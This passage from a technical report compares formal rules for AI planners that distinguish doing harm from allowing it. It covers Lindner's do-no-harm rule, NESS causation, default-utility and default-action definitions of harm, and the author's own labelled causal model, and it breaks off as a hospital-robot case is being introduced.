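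One of their examples is the bystander who can divert a runaway trolley. Four variables record the positions of the trolley and the lever, whether the five people on the right-hand track are alive, and whether the man on the left-hand track is alive. The agent can pull the lever or do nothing. At time 1 the trolley enters whichever track the lever points to, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The goal is that the five survive. The lever points right at the start, so the agent can achieve this only by pulling the lever at time 0.

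### Leaving actions out

In 1994, Weld and Etzioni proposed rules against harm for planning software. As Lindner and colleagues describe them, these rules permit a harm in the final state if it was already present in the initial state. This seems to let a planner cure an infection and bring it back later in the same plan. One version also forbids harm that the plan later repairs.

Lindner and colleagues compare plans with one another instead of comparing the end of a plan with its beginning. A plan passes their do-no-harm rule if and only if every morally bad fact in its final state would still hold no matter which subset of its actions one replaced with empty actions. If leaving out one action makes a later one impossible, the program skips the later action too.

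Pulling the lever fails the test, because the man on the left dies and replacing the pull with the empty action would save him. Doing nothing passes, although five people die. Any plan that consists only of empty actions passes, however much harm it allows, because there is nothing in it to replace. Unlike the doctrine of doing and allowing, the rule is absolute, so it would forbid pulling the lever even to save five million people. Lindner and colleagues' version of the doctrine of double effect permits the pull, because the man's death is not a means of saving the five.

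Their Asimovian rule, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, does not distinguish between doing and allowing harm. A plan is permissible only if no available plan could have avoided any of the harms in its final state. In the trolley case, the agent has no permissible plan, because pulling the lever would save the five and doing nothing would save the one. Philosophers who reject the doctrine of doing and allowing would usually tell the agent to minimise the harm, so the rule does not match their view either.

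The do-no-harm rule has to consider every subset of a plan's actions, because leaving out just one action, or all of them, may not reveal the harm. Suppose a robot gives a patient two doses of a drug, either of which would kill him. He would still die if the robot left out one dose, so only leaving out both reveals the harm. Now suppose a patient starts out in pain, and the robot relieves the pain and later brings it back. He would also have been in pain if the robot had done nothing, but the rule rejects the plan because leaving out only the last action would have kept him comfortable.

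This makes the rule slow to check. A plan with 10 actions has 1,024 subsets, and a plan with 30 has more than a billion. Lindner and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-complete. For problems in co-NP, a negative answer always has a short proof, and here one can show that a plan fails by naming a subset of actions and simulating the plan without them. Showing that a plan passes requires ruling out every subset, and in the worst case every known method takes an amount of work that grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

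The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a plan. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to variables satisfies a set of conditions. Each of the plan's early actions makes one variable true, and leaving that action out keeps the variable false. The plan's harm is avoidable exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so finding the right actions to leave out is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

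Checking the Asimovian rule is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a planning task has a solution at all. The program has to consider everything the agent could have done, not only shortened versions of its plan. A rule that permits an agent to allow harm is therefore easier to check than one that forbids it, unless the two rules' complexity classes turn out to be equal. This gives programmers a practical reason, though not a moral one, to prefer the permissive rule.

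A planner also has to find permissible plans. *Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018), a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, built the do-no-harm rule into a search program. The program penalises an unfinished plan according to how many of its harms the agent could have avoided by leaving out some of the actions so far. It cannot discard such a plan, because a later action may repair the harm. To save work, it stores the states that the shortened plans lead to and updates each by one step, but the number of updates can still double with every new action.

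### An abstention test for whole plans

Replacing an action with the empty one is much like supposing that the agent does not exercise agency at that moment, as in Donagan's abstention test. Lindner and colleagues do not mention Donagan, and the comparison is the present author's. For a plan with a single action, the two tests coincide. For longer plans, the rule covers abstaining at any combination of moments, not only throughout. The patient whose pain returns would have been in pain if the robot had abstained throughout. Donagan's test, applied to the whole period, therefore implies that the robot merely allows his pain, whereas the step that ends the relief violates the planning rule.

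The planning rule also shares some of the abstention test's strengths and weaknesses. If keeping still is the empty action, the rule's verdict on Henry matches most people's in both of Quinn's cases. But it permits Agent to keep sitting on Patient's chest until Patient suffocates. To forbid this, the modeller would have to treat sitting there as an action that Agent keeps performing. The modeller would also have to represent spasms as outside events.

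Sassan, the assassin whose colleague Baxter will shoot Victor if he does not, is a worse problem. The following translation of his story into a planning task is again the present author's own:

- **Variables:** whether Victor is alive and whether Baxter is alive.
- **Actions:** shoot Victor, shoot Baxter, or do nothing.
- **Outside event:** at time 1, if Victor and Baxter are both alive, Baxter kills Victor.
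- **Bad facts:** Victor is dead; Baxter is dead.

Sassan shoots Victor at time 0. If we replace the shot with the empty action, Baxter kills Victor at time 1. The do-no-harm rule permits the murder because Victor is dead in the final state either way. It forbids Sassan to shoot Baxter, which is the only way he can save Victor, because Baxter would have lived if Sassan had done nothing. The Asimovian rule forbids the murder, since shooting Baxter would have kept Victor alive, but it also forbids Sassan's other two options.

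Adding "Sassan has killed Victor" to the list of bad facts would assume what the rule is supposed to establish. Howard-Snyder raised the same objection to a similar repair of Bennett's test.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler rule that avoids this result. A plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and is among the effects of one of the plan's own actions. If the modeller lists Victor's death as an effect of shooting him, the plan fails no matter what Baxter would have done. The rule also requires no search through subsets. For each bad fact, the program adds a variable that records whether an action has produced it, and adds to the goal the condition that the fact is either absent or not produced, so an ordinary planner will find only permissible plans.

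The verdict now depends entirely on which effects are listed for each action. In Krarup and colleagues' trolley model, the one man's death is a direct effect of pulling the lever, so the rule forbids pulling it. In Lindner and colleagues' model, pulling only moves the lever, and the trolley's own movement kills the man, so the simpler rule would permit pulling it. The rule resembles Foot's account, except that the modeller has to decide in advance how much of the harmful sequence to include in each action.

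### The NESS test and the two factories

Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, object to shortcuts of this kind. A model that lists the man's death as a direct effect of pulling the lever represents the pull as if it were a shooting. Comparing the world before and after the action does not work either. If a hitman shoots the man before the trolley changes track, the man's death is one of the changes, but the person at the lever did not cause it. Sarmiento and colleagues want the model to describe each small step, and a separate definition of causation to connect the steps.

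They illustrate the difficulty with two factories that discharge waste into a lake. One makes loudspeakers and the other makes life-saving medicine, and the plant that normally treats the medicine factory's waste has broken down. Either discharge alone would pollute the lake so badly that a village would lose its drinking water. Suppose that automated agents start both factories at the same time. The village would have lost its water even if only one factory had run, so by the but-for test neither factory caused the loss.

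Lindner and colleagues' subsets solve this problem only if the same agent runs both factories. If each factory has its own agent, and each agent's model represents the other factory as an outside event, both plans pass and neither agent counts as having done harm.

The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright introduced in the 1980s, counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the result. Starting the loudspeaker factory and starting the medicine factory are both causes, because each is necessary to a different sufficient set. The medicine factory's set also contains the breakdown of the treatment plant. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, only starting that factory is a cause, because the lake is already over the limit when the medicine factory's waste arrives.

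Sarmiento and colleagues turn this test into a procedure for an action language, a notation in which events change facts from one moment to the next. In outline, the procedure has three steps:

1. Take the conditions that triggered the harm, and find a set of actual facts that is just enough to satisfy them.
2. For each fact in the set, go back to the event that last made it true, and check that it stayed true until the harm occurred.
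3. Find out what triggered that event and enabled it to have its effects, and repeat the search until it reaches the agents' actions.

An event gets credit only for the changes it actually made, so waste that arrives too late does not count. The same feature gives the right answer about Sassan, although this application is the present author's. The search leads from Victor's death to Sassan's shot and finds no event of Baxter's, because Baxter never fires.

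Sarmiento and colleagues strictly separate causation from responsibility, as another example shows. A man will receive an electric shock if the power is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. Someone closes switch 2, and a moment later someone else closes switch 3 just as a third person turns on the power. Sarmiento and colleagues considered counting only switch 2 and the power as causes, since switch 3 was closed later and made no difference. They decided that all three actions are causes, and that which switch was closed first bears on responsibility, which they consider a matter of policy, not fact.

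All causes in this system are events, and a person who does nothing produces no event. An engineer who could have shut down the factories but did not is therefore not a cause of the village's loss. Sarmiento and colleagues regard this as a gap to fill, because an agent's failure to prevent harm matters to an ethical assessment. The facts in a sufficient set can be negative, however, so if a harm occurs only when a filter is missing, someone who removed the filter is a cause. If the filter was missing from the start, the search for causes ends at the initial state, and no one is identified as a cause.

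They also hope to distinguish causing from enabling, as when someone forgets to close a door and a burglar walks in. They suggest starting from the debate about euthanasia, where the difference between killing and letting die already matters in practice.

This rule comes closest of the planning rules to Foot's idea of a harmful sequence. It also resembles Ned Hall's definition of production, though Hall would not count removing the filter as producing the harm. Logicians are still revising definitions of this type. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) proposes two such definitions for systems that change both continuously and in discrete steps, in response to the view that a definition of causation should be counterfactual.

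### Causing an outcome below the default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use causal models instead of plans. In such a model, some variables get their values from outside, and an equation determines each of the others. To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its equation with the new value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Sassan's story needs only three variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. S is whether Sassan fires, B is whether Baxter fires, and D is whether Victor dies:

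B = 1 − S

D = max(S, B)

Sassan fires, so S = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. If we set S to 0, B becomes 1 and D remains 1, so Sassan's shot fails the but-for test. The equations are my own, but they follow the pattern of an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body.

Beckers and colleagues solve such cases with a definition of actual causation from Halpern's earlier work. It keeps the but-for test but lets one hold other variables at the values they actually had. If we hold B at 0, because Baxter did not in fact fire, then setting S to 0 makes D = 0. Sassan's shot is therefore a cause of Victor's death. More exactly, X = x rather than X = x′ causes φ rather than φ′ if and only if three conditions hold:

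- X = x and φ are both actually true;
- there is a set of other variables such that, if one holds them at their actual values and sets X to x′, then φ′ is true and φ is false;
- X = x contains nothing superfluous.

This definition is one of several. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), researchers have not found a universal mathematical definition of actual causality, and some now argue for having more than one.

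A variable in a causal model can represent that someone did not act, so omissions can be causes too. Beckers and colleagues therefore need something besides causation to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. They give each outcome a utility for the person affected and add a default utility, which represents how well off that person should be by default. On their definition, an act harms someone if and only if the outcome is worse than the default and the act, rather than some alternative, causes that outcome rather than a better one.

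Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but if the default is that he has none, Batman does him no harm. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, the default may be that he gets a set, and then Batman harms him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can treat this as a disagreement about the default.

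The default works somewhat like Woollard's normal presuppositions, but it determines whether there is any harm at all, while they help to distinguish doing harm from allowing it.

Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have left the person worse off. Their example is a driverless car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Bob, in the driver's seat, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If we hold fixed that he never hit the stationary vehicle, he would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because without the swerve he would have had a worse crash.

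Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car strictly harmed him. As with Bennett's count for a robot, adding an action to the list can change the verdict.

### Comparing the action with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, choose a default action instead of a default utility. The harm an action does is the amount by which the person would have been better off if the agent had taken the default action, or zero if the person would not have been better off. If the outcome of the default action is uncertain, one takes an average:

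h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yₐ₀ = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(a₀, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, a₀ the default action, x the circumstances and y the actual outcome. The sum covers every outcome y* that the default action might have had.

They apply this to two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rate is 80 per cent for both. But nobody dies because of treatment 1, while half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. Compared with no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

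A planner can then subtract the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the ordinary utility. If survival is worth 1 and λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. This is closer to the doctrine of doing and allowing than Lindner and colleagues' absolute prohibition, because it makes harm harder to justify but not impossible. In practice, the penalty may reduce the benefit only slightly. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found a dose that reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit of treatment by only 2 per cent.

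They also prove that an objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and actual outcomes cannot give a planner the same protection. Under mild assumptions, for any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make it favour a needlessly harmful action. A designer could penalise deaths after treatment 2, for example, but the penalty would no longer fit if the treatments' effects changed.

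*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar comparison to systems that learn by trial and error over many steps. It defines an action's harm rate at a given step as the share of individuals who would do better under an alternative that is worse on average. Treatment 2 has a harm rate of 10 per cent compared with no treatment, even though it raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent.

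If the default is to do nothing, Richens and colleagues' definition is the abstention test with a measure of how much harm is done. But they allow other defaults. A passer-by with no duty of care does no harm by leaving a patient untreated, because the default is not to treat, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 does harm by leaving the same patient untreated, because the default is to treat. The definition then depends on what the agent ought to do, much like Thomson's condition on letting die, so using it to explain why the doctor has the stricter duty would be circular.

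Beckers and colleagues offer a counterexample in which a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine, and the patient has a very rare and severe allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor cannot have harmed the patient by prescribing the medicine. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks whether the medicine harmed the patient wants a comparison with no medicine. This is reasonable for discussing a case afterwards, but a planner's comparison has to be chosen before it acts.

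They disagree about pre-emption too. By the simple formula, Sassan's shot does Victor no harm compared with not shooting, since Baxter would have killed him. In a parallel case with two thieves, Richens and colleagues hold the second thief's behaviour at its actual value and measure only the direct harm. But they do not always do this. In one of their stories, Alice steals a dollar from Bob before Eve can steal two. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead before Eve can torture him to death. The equations are the same, but Alice seems to harm Bob in the robbery and not in the shooting, so they measure direct harm in the first case and total harm in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that, without a principle for choosing between the two measures, modellers can get the result they want.

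Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition implies harm where there is none, because it allows any choice of variables to hold fixed. They imagine an officer who could swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although the officer could not have saved him.

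Another of their counterexamples concerns the difference between doing and allowing. Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice owes Bob nothing and keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. The default utility has to be high enough for the robbery to count as a harm. But Bob would also have been better off if Alice had given him the clubs, so she counts as harming him too. A single default utility cannot distinguish Eve from Alice, who only failed to prevent the robbery, because it attaches to the outcome they share. Setting a default action for each of them makes the distinction possible.

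The table applies the rules to Sassan and to a bystander who watches a swimmer drown. The verdicts and the comparisons with philosophical accounts are the present author's. They assume that the modeller lists death as an effect of shooting, that the default utility is the utility of survival, and that the default action is to do nothing.

| Rule | Closest philosophical account | Bystander | Sassan |
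|---|---|---|---|
| Do-no-harm (Lindner and colleagues) | Donagan's abstention test | Permits | Permits |
| Asimovian (Lindner and colleagues) | None; ignores the distinction | Forbids | Forbids |
| Listed effects (Krarup and colleagues) | Foot's sequences, drawn by the modeller | Permits | Forbids |
| NESS (Sarmiento and colleagues) | Foot's sequences, traced through events | Not a cause | Cause |
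| Default utility (Beckers and colleagues) | Causation that includes omissions | Harm | Harm |
| Default action (Richens and colleagues) | Donagan's abstention test, with amounts | No harm | No total harm, but direct harm |

Most people would say that the bystander allows a death and that Sassan brings one about. The two rules based only on what actually happened both fit this judgment. The default-action rule fits it only if the modeller knows to hold Baxter's behaviour fixed.

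### Inferring harm from behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how much an outside observer can learn from a system's choices and their results about whether the system believes it avoids doing harm. They treat the system as if it had an internal causal model, and call any probability that follows from the model one of its beliefs. They assume that the system chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in the model, and that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct. Under these assumptions, the observer can use its behaviour to set bounds on how much counterfactual harm it believes it does, but generally cannot determine the exact amount.

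The two treatments illustrate this, though Bellot and colleagues do not use them. Suppose 80 per cent of patients survive with treatment and 50 per cent without it. The treatment may have killed nobody who would otherwise have lived, or it may have killed as many as 20 per cent of all patients. One system might believe that the treatment works like treatment 1 and harms nobody, and another that it works like treatment 2 and harms one patient in ten. Both would choose to treat, and the survival figures would fit either belief.

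Bellot and colleagues add that a system's behaviour places similar limits on what it could believe under some other accounts of harm. The limits are much less useful for a counterfactual measure of fairness, because any behaviour is compatible with the system believing that its decisions are perfectly fair. An auditor who wants to know whether a planner avoids harm, and not just whether it achieves good survival rates, therefore has to examine its causal model as well as its record.

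## Writing sequences and barriers into a causal model

An auditor with a planner's causal model can work out which acts lead to which harms, but may still be unable to tell whether an act does harm or allows it. The equations specify how each variable depends on the others, but not whether the dependence runs through a moving object or a missing barrier, which is the difference that matters to Foot and Woollard. The applications to Push, Gate and Sassan in this section are the present author's.

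### Two stories with the same equation

In this version of Push, a vehicle stands on a slope with a person at the bottom. Agent pushes the vehicle, and it kills the person. In Gate, the vehicle is already rolling towards the person and a closed gate would stop it, but Agent removes the gate. Let A be 1 if Agent acts, D be 1 if the person dies, R be 1 if the vehicle rolls, and G be 1 if the gate is in the way.

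Push: R = A, D = R

Gate: G = 1 − A, D = 1 − G

Substituting for R in the first model gives D = A, and substituting for G in the second gives D = 1 − (1 − A) = A. In both models, the person dies if and only if Agent acts, so a test that uses only this equation must treat the push and the removal alike. The but-for test, the NESS test and Halpern's definition all correctly imply that Agent caused the death in both stories, but this does not show whether he did harm or allowed it.

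Adding background conditions does not distinguish Gate from Push. Gate needs a vehicle that is already moving, and Push needs one standing on the slope. If V represents whether the required vehicle is there, both models give D = min(V, A).

Keeping the intermediate variables may not distinguish Gate from Push, because a modeller could replace G with O, which is 1 if the path is open. The equations for Gate would then be O = A and D = O, which differ from those for Push only in one letter. The standard definition of a causal model, which Beckers and colleagues use, does not require 1 to stand for presence and 0 for absence.

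### Hall's argument and the replies

Ned Hall argued in 2007 that two situations can have the same equations but different causal structures. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* illustrates the problem with two stories. In one, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. In the other, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a king's coffee, but an assassin decides at the last minute not to add poison, and the king survives.

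Both stories fit the equation Z = max(X, Y), with every variable equal to 1. In the first, X and Y are the two throws and Z is the breaking of the window. In the second, X is the assassin's restraint, Y is the antidote and Z is the king's survival. Billy's throw seems to be a cause of the breaking, but the antidote does not seem to be a cause of the survival, since there was no poison. Both are represented by Y = 1, so any definition of causation applied to this equation alone must misclassify one of them.

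Hall concluded that a model must also record which state of each variable is its default. Beckers and Vennekens (2014), in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, explain Hall's 2007 definition in terms of "reductions", variants of the actual situation in which every variable has either its actual value or its default value. One event causes another if, in some reduction where both still occur, the second would not have occurred without the first. If not throwing is the default, then in one reduction only Billy throws, and the breaking depends on his throw. If unpoisoned coffee is the default, no reduction contains poison, so the king's survival never depends on the antidote.

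Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, answered Hall's critique and gave counterexamples to Hall's new theory. Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) argued instead that the problem was the model, which left out essential structure. McDonald agrees but thinks that "essential" needs a definition. McDonald finds defaults unattractive because they may depend on conventions, such as who may borrow pens from a department office, and causation should not depend on conventions.

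McDonald solves this by requiring a model to include any variable that partially mediates between two others. In the king's case, the missing variable is N, which is 1 if the antidote neutralises poison. The equations become N = min(1 − X, Y) and Z = max(X, N). N only partially mediates between the assassin's choice and the king's survival, because X remains in the equation for Z. The antidote can now affect survival only through N, and without poison it has nothing to neutralise. The definition of causation that McDonald uses does not allow us to suppose that the assassin had added poison, because this would change N from its actual value. The antidote is therefore not a cause, and the modeller did not have to choose any defaults.

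This solution doesn't separate Push from Gate. R fully mediates between Agent's push and the death, because A drops out of the equation for D once R is included. G fully mediates in the same way, and McDonald allows modellers to omit such variables. This is hardly a defect in McDonald's principle, which concerns whether one event caused another, and Agent caused the death in both stories. Separating doing from allowing requires distinguishing between kinds of causal link.

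### What production means in formal work

Hall's earlier notion of production does draw such a distinction. Hall often represents causal structure with neuron diagrams. Each neuron either fires or stays off, and arrows show which neurons stimulate or inhibit others. As Beckers and Vennekens summarise it, one event produces another if and only if a path of firing neurons leads from the first to the second. In Push, the neurons for the push, the rolling and the death all fire. In Gate, Agent's neuron turns off the neuron for the gate, which breaks the path.

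Beckers and Vennekens translate this idea into CP-logic, a language in which each law represents one causal mechanism. Every variable starts false. When a law's conditions hold, the law can make a variable true, either with certainty or with some probability. To test whether C produced E, they discard every law that did not operate before E occurred and every law whose effect was already true. They then fix the remaining laws to their actual results and check whether E could have failed to occur without C.

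In Beckers and Vennekens's example, Assassin poisons a victim's meal, and the victim dies just before dessert. Murderer has poisoned the dessert, and Backup was ready to act if Assassin did not. On the production definition, Assassin is a cause to degree 1, because the laws about Backup and the dessert are left out, and without them the victim would certainly have lived if Assassin had not acted. On the but-for test the degree is 0, because the dessert would have killed him anyway. Two other definitions give 1 − r and (1 − r)(1 − q), where r is the probability that Backup would have acted and q the probability that Murderer would poison the dessert. With r = 0.8 and q = 0.5, these come to 0.2 and 0.1. Beckers and Vennekens don't think only one of the four answers is right. A court assessing responsibility and a planner trying to prevent murders may need different ones.

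A modeller could write Gate in CP-logic in two ways. The first uses one law by which the gate stays in place unless Agent removes it, and another by which the person dies if the vehicle is rolling and there is no gate. The law that keeps the gate in place never operated in the actual story, so the test discards it. Without that law there would be no gate even if Agent had not acted, and the person would still die. Agent's act therefore does not produce the death, which agrees with Foot's view that he merely allows it. The second way uses a single law by which the person dies if the vehicle is rolling and Agent removes the gate. That law did operate, and without the removal the person would have lived, so the removal produces the death.

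Other definitions of production do not exclude missing barriers. Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, treat production as necessary but not sufficient for causation, and base their definition of production on contributing causes. One fact directly contributes to another if it belongs to a set of actual facts that is sufficient for the other under the equations, but would not be sufficient without it. When two rocks break a bottle together, both throws contribute, although the breaking depends on neither. If Suzy's rock arrives first, the model must also include timing to exclude Billy's. Since contributing facts can be negative, the missing gate contributes to the death in Gate just as the rolling vehicle does in Push.

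*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim 2026) combines production with dependence. On its definition, every intermediate step between a cause and its effect must itself be a cause, and the alternative to the cause must not bring about the effect in the same sense. A switch that sends current through one of two circuits to the same light is therefore not a cause of the light coming on, since the light comes on whichever way the switch is set. Andreas and Guenther (2022) also object that the strategy counterfactual accounts use to solve pre-emption gives the wrong results for switches. On Lee and Bareinboim's definition, Agent's act is a cause in both Push and Gate, because the absence of the gate can be an intermediate cause.

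Lee and Bareinboim's definition also implies, surprisingly, that Sassan's shot is not a cause of Victor's death. The three equations for his case in the previous section, in which Baxter fires if and only if Sassan does not, have the same form as their example of a switch that controls a light both directly and through a relay. Lee and Bareinboim accept such results, arguing that any definition that excludes switches must also exclude pre-emption in so simple a model. Suzy's throw is a cause in their model of Suzy and Billy, which has separate variables for throwing a rock and hitting the bottle. Whether Sassan's shot counts as a cause would thus depend on how much the modeller included between the trigger and the death.

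Denecker, Bogaerts and Vennekens (2019), in *Explaining Actual Causation in Terms of Possible Causal Processes*, come closer to what an account of barriers needs. They argue that a model should distinguish the conditions that trigger a mechanism from those that can make it fail, and they develop a relative of CP-logic that represents mechanisms and processes explicitly. In Gate, the rolling vehicle would be the trigger for the collision, and the gate would be a condition that could prevent it. The model then includes this distinction, but the modeller still has to decide which conditions are triggers.

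Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia brought causal links into computational ethics in a series of papers, including one from 2018, and Sarmiento and colleagues continue that work. Their action language describes each moment by a complete list of facts, which contains either f or its negation ¬f for every property f. If f is "the gate is in place", removing the gate is an event that makes ¬f true. The search for causes follows the link to this absence exactly as it would follow a link to a positive fact.

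### A model with labels

The following construction is the present author's own. It adds two kinds of label to an ordinary causal model, so that a program can apply a simplified version of Woollard's account:

- **Type:** each value that a variable actually has is either substantial, meaning fit to be part of a sequence, or an absence.
- **Owner:** each barrier belongs to the agent, the victim, someone else or nobody.

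The program then searches for a path from the act to the harm. Each value on the path must directly contribute to the next, in Beckers and Vennekens's sense. If every value on some path is either substantial or the absence of the victim's barrier, the agent does harm. If the harm depends on the agent's conduct but there is no such path, the agent merely allows it.

| Case | Path | Value that is not substantial | Verdict |
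|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Agent pushes → vehicle rolls → person dies | None | Does |
| Gate, Agent's gate | Agent removes gate → gate absent → person dies | Absence of Agent's barrier | Allows |
| Gate, victim's gate | Agent removes gate → gate absent → person dies | Absence of victim's barrier | Does |

The model also gives the right verdict on Sassan, because his shot contributes directly to Victor's death and Baxter's failure to fire does not. It can also handle Landslide, in which a pushed car sets off a landslide that removes a rock from the car's path. One causal path runs through the missing rock and another through the rolling of the car, and the program needs only one path of the second kind. In Impoverished Village, the telephone call causes several positive events at the bank, but every path from those events to the villagers' deaths runs through the missing money.

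Switches are harder for the program to classify. Suppose Agent diverts the vehicle onto a side road that rejoins the main road above the person. The diversion puts the vehicle on the side road, which leads to the death, so the program finds a path of substantial values and implies that Agent does harm. But he has only changed the route of a vehicle that would have killed the person anyway. Adding Lee and Bareinboim's condition about the alternative would correct this verdict, but the model would then need more variables to give the right verdict about Sassan.

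Once the labels are in place, the program removes every absence that does not concern the victim's barrier, then follows the remaining links outward from the act. It follows each link at most once, so searching a model with 1,000 variables and 5,000 links takes at most about 6,000 steps. Identifying which links are real contributions may take longer, because an equation with k yes-or-no inputs can have 2ᵏ combinations to check, but with five inputs that is only 32.

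This compares well with Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm rule, which may require a program to consider every subset of a plan's actions. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm takes time that grows with the square of the number of variables, provided that the number of direct causes per variable and the length of paths are limited. They tested it on random models with up to 20 variables. The labelled search is faster because people have already done the hardest part, which is choosing the labels.

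### When the missing gate becomes an open path

The labels are also the weakest part of the construction. Suppose a modeller describes the same result of Agent's act as "path open" instead of "gate absent". An open path sounds like a positive state of the world, so the modeller labels it substantial. The program now finds a path of substantial values from Agent's act to the death, which implies that he does harm even though the gate is his own.

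Planning software can make the same change automatically. Some planners accept only positive conditions, so a program that prepares tasks for them creates a new variable for each negative condition. For example, every action that makes "gate present" false also makes "gate absent" true, and vice versa. The planner can still find the same plans. But if the labelling rule treats true values as substantial and false ones as absences, the translation changes the label from allowing to doing.

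A partial remedy is to give the translated variable the same label as the original, so that "gate absent" still counts as an absence even though its value is "true". The verdict would then no longer depend on how the software translates the variable, but it would still depend on the modeller's wording, since the modeller could have started with "path open". Bennett designed his count to keep verdicts from depending on wording, and Woollard's extension of it would label the missing gate an absence under either name, because most of the places the gate could be are out of the vehicle's way. But the modeller would then need a suitable range of possible places and a way to measure it, and Bennett's count already faced both difficulties.

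The level of detail matters as well as the wording. If the modeller leaves out G, as McDonald's principle allows, a single link leads from Agent's act to the death. Both ends are substantial, so the program implies that he does harm. A model used to distinguish doing from allowing must therefore include barriers that a model used only to find causes can omit.

Adding detail can cause the opposite mistake. In a simple model of a shooting, a path runs from pulling the trigger to the bullet to the death. A more detailed model includes the sear, the catch that the trigger moves out of the way. The path then runs through the absence of a barrier that belongs to the shooter, so he seems merely to allow the death. Gallow (2023), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, offers a theory whose claims about causation always still hold when variables are added. The labelled model has no such guarantee, and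 even Gallow's guarantee would not by itself determine how to label a renamed variable.

### Where the labels could come from

Physics could supply many of the labels for type. We could confirm with instruments that momentum passes from Agent to the vehicle and then to the person in Push, whereas none passes from the removed gate to the person in Gate. The readings would be the same whether someone described a missing gate or an open path. But a measure based on energy can misclassify harms that take energy away. If cold is only a lack of heat, someone who kills a person in a locked room by switching on a freezer seems to act through an absence. To count this as doing harm, the modeller would have to label cold as substantial or treat the room's warmth as belonging to the victim.

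We cannot find out who owns the gate by measuring it. A program could look up legal title, but that may not settle who has the relevant claim. On Woollard's account, as Blair explains it, a barrier's absence can also be part of the sequence if the victim does not own the barrier but has a claim to it that does not rest on need. A hospital's inventory might list a ventilator's owner without showing whether any patient has such a claim.

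Foot's account requires only the labels for type. The program would count an agent as doing harm only if a path to the harm consisted entirely of substantial values, so Agent would only allow the death in Gate even if the gate belonged to the victim. Foot distinguishes sustaining a sequence from enabling it to continue but gives no test for the distinction. The labels would provide one, since giving a slowing vehicle another shove adds a substantial value to the path, while removing a gate adds an absence. But the test would be only as reliable as the labels, and the program would reproduce Foot's implausible verdicts about the bombed dam and the gun unless the modeller left out the dam and the sear.

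McMahan's account requires less information about what is substantial and more about each barrier's history. In a labelled model, a missing barrier would break the path if and only if the agent had provided it and it was either not yet operative or not self-sustaining. A program could use a log of events to determine who put up the gate, and the vehicle's position to determine whether the gate was already holding the vehicle back. If Agent put up the gate himself and removes it before the vehicle arrives, he allows the death.

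If the vehicle is already resting against the gate, the verdict depends on whether the gate needs anything more from Agent. A sensor could show that the gate will stand without further effort, and if it will, he does harm by removing it. But McMahan later held that aid is not self-sustaining if it uses what properly belongs to its provider, and on that view he only allows the death. We could not choose between these answers from the log alone.

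The labels also show where McMahan and Woollard differ. Suppose Agent puts up a gate that belongs to the victim, then removes it before the vehicle arrives. If providing a barrier means putting it in place, McMahan's rule implies that Agent allows the death, while Woollard's account implies that he does harm. To represent this disagreement, a program needs to record both who owns each barrier and who installed it.

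Woollard's account needs the most labels. The program would need labels for what people normally presuppose, so that an actor's absence from a performance could count as substantial. To handle the gun, it would also need a label for barriers that are part of the device that does the harm. For Woollard, belonging already includes some protection against having harm done to what is one's own, so the designer must settle part of the moral question before the search begins. If two designers disagree about whose gate it is and enter different owners, the same program will classify Agent as doing harm in one case and merely allowing it in the other.

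## An agent that stops giving aid

Ownership, timing and the wording of a model matter most for an agent that is already keeping someone alive, because it can bring about a death by doing less than before. Except where a source is named, the cases, calculations and tables in this section are original to this report.

A patient cannot breathe unaided and will die within a minute if he gets no air. A hospital robot cuts off his air in one of four ways:

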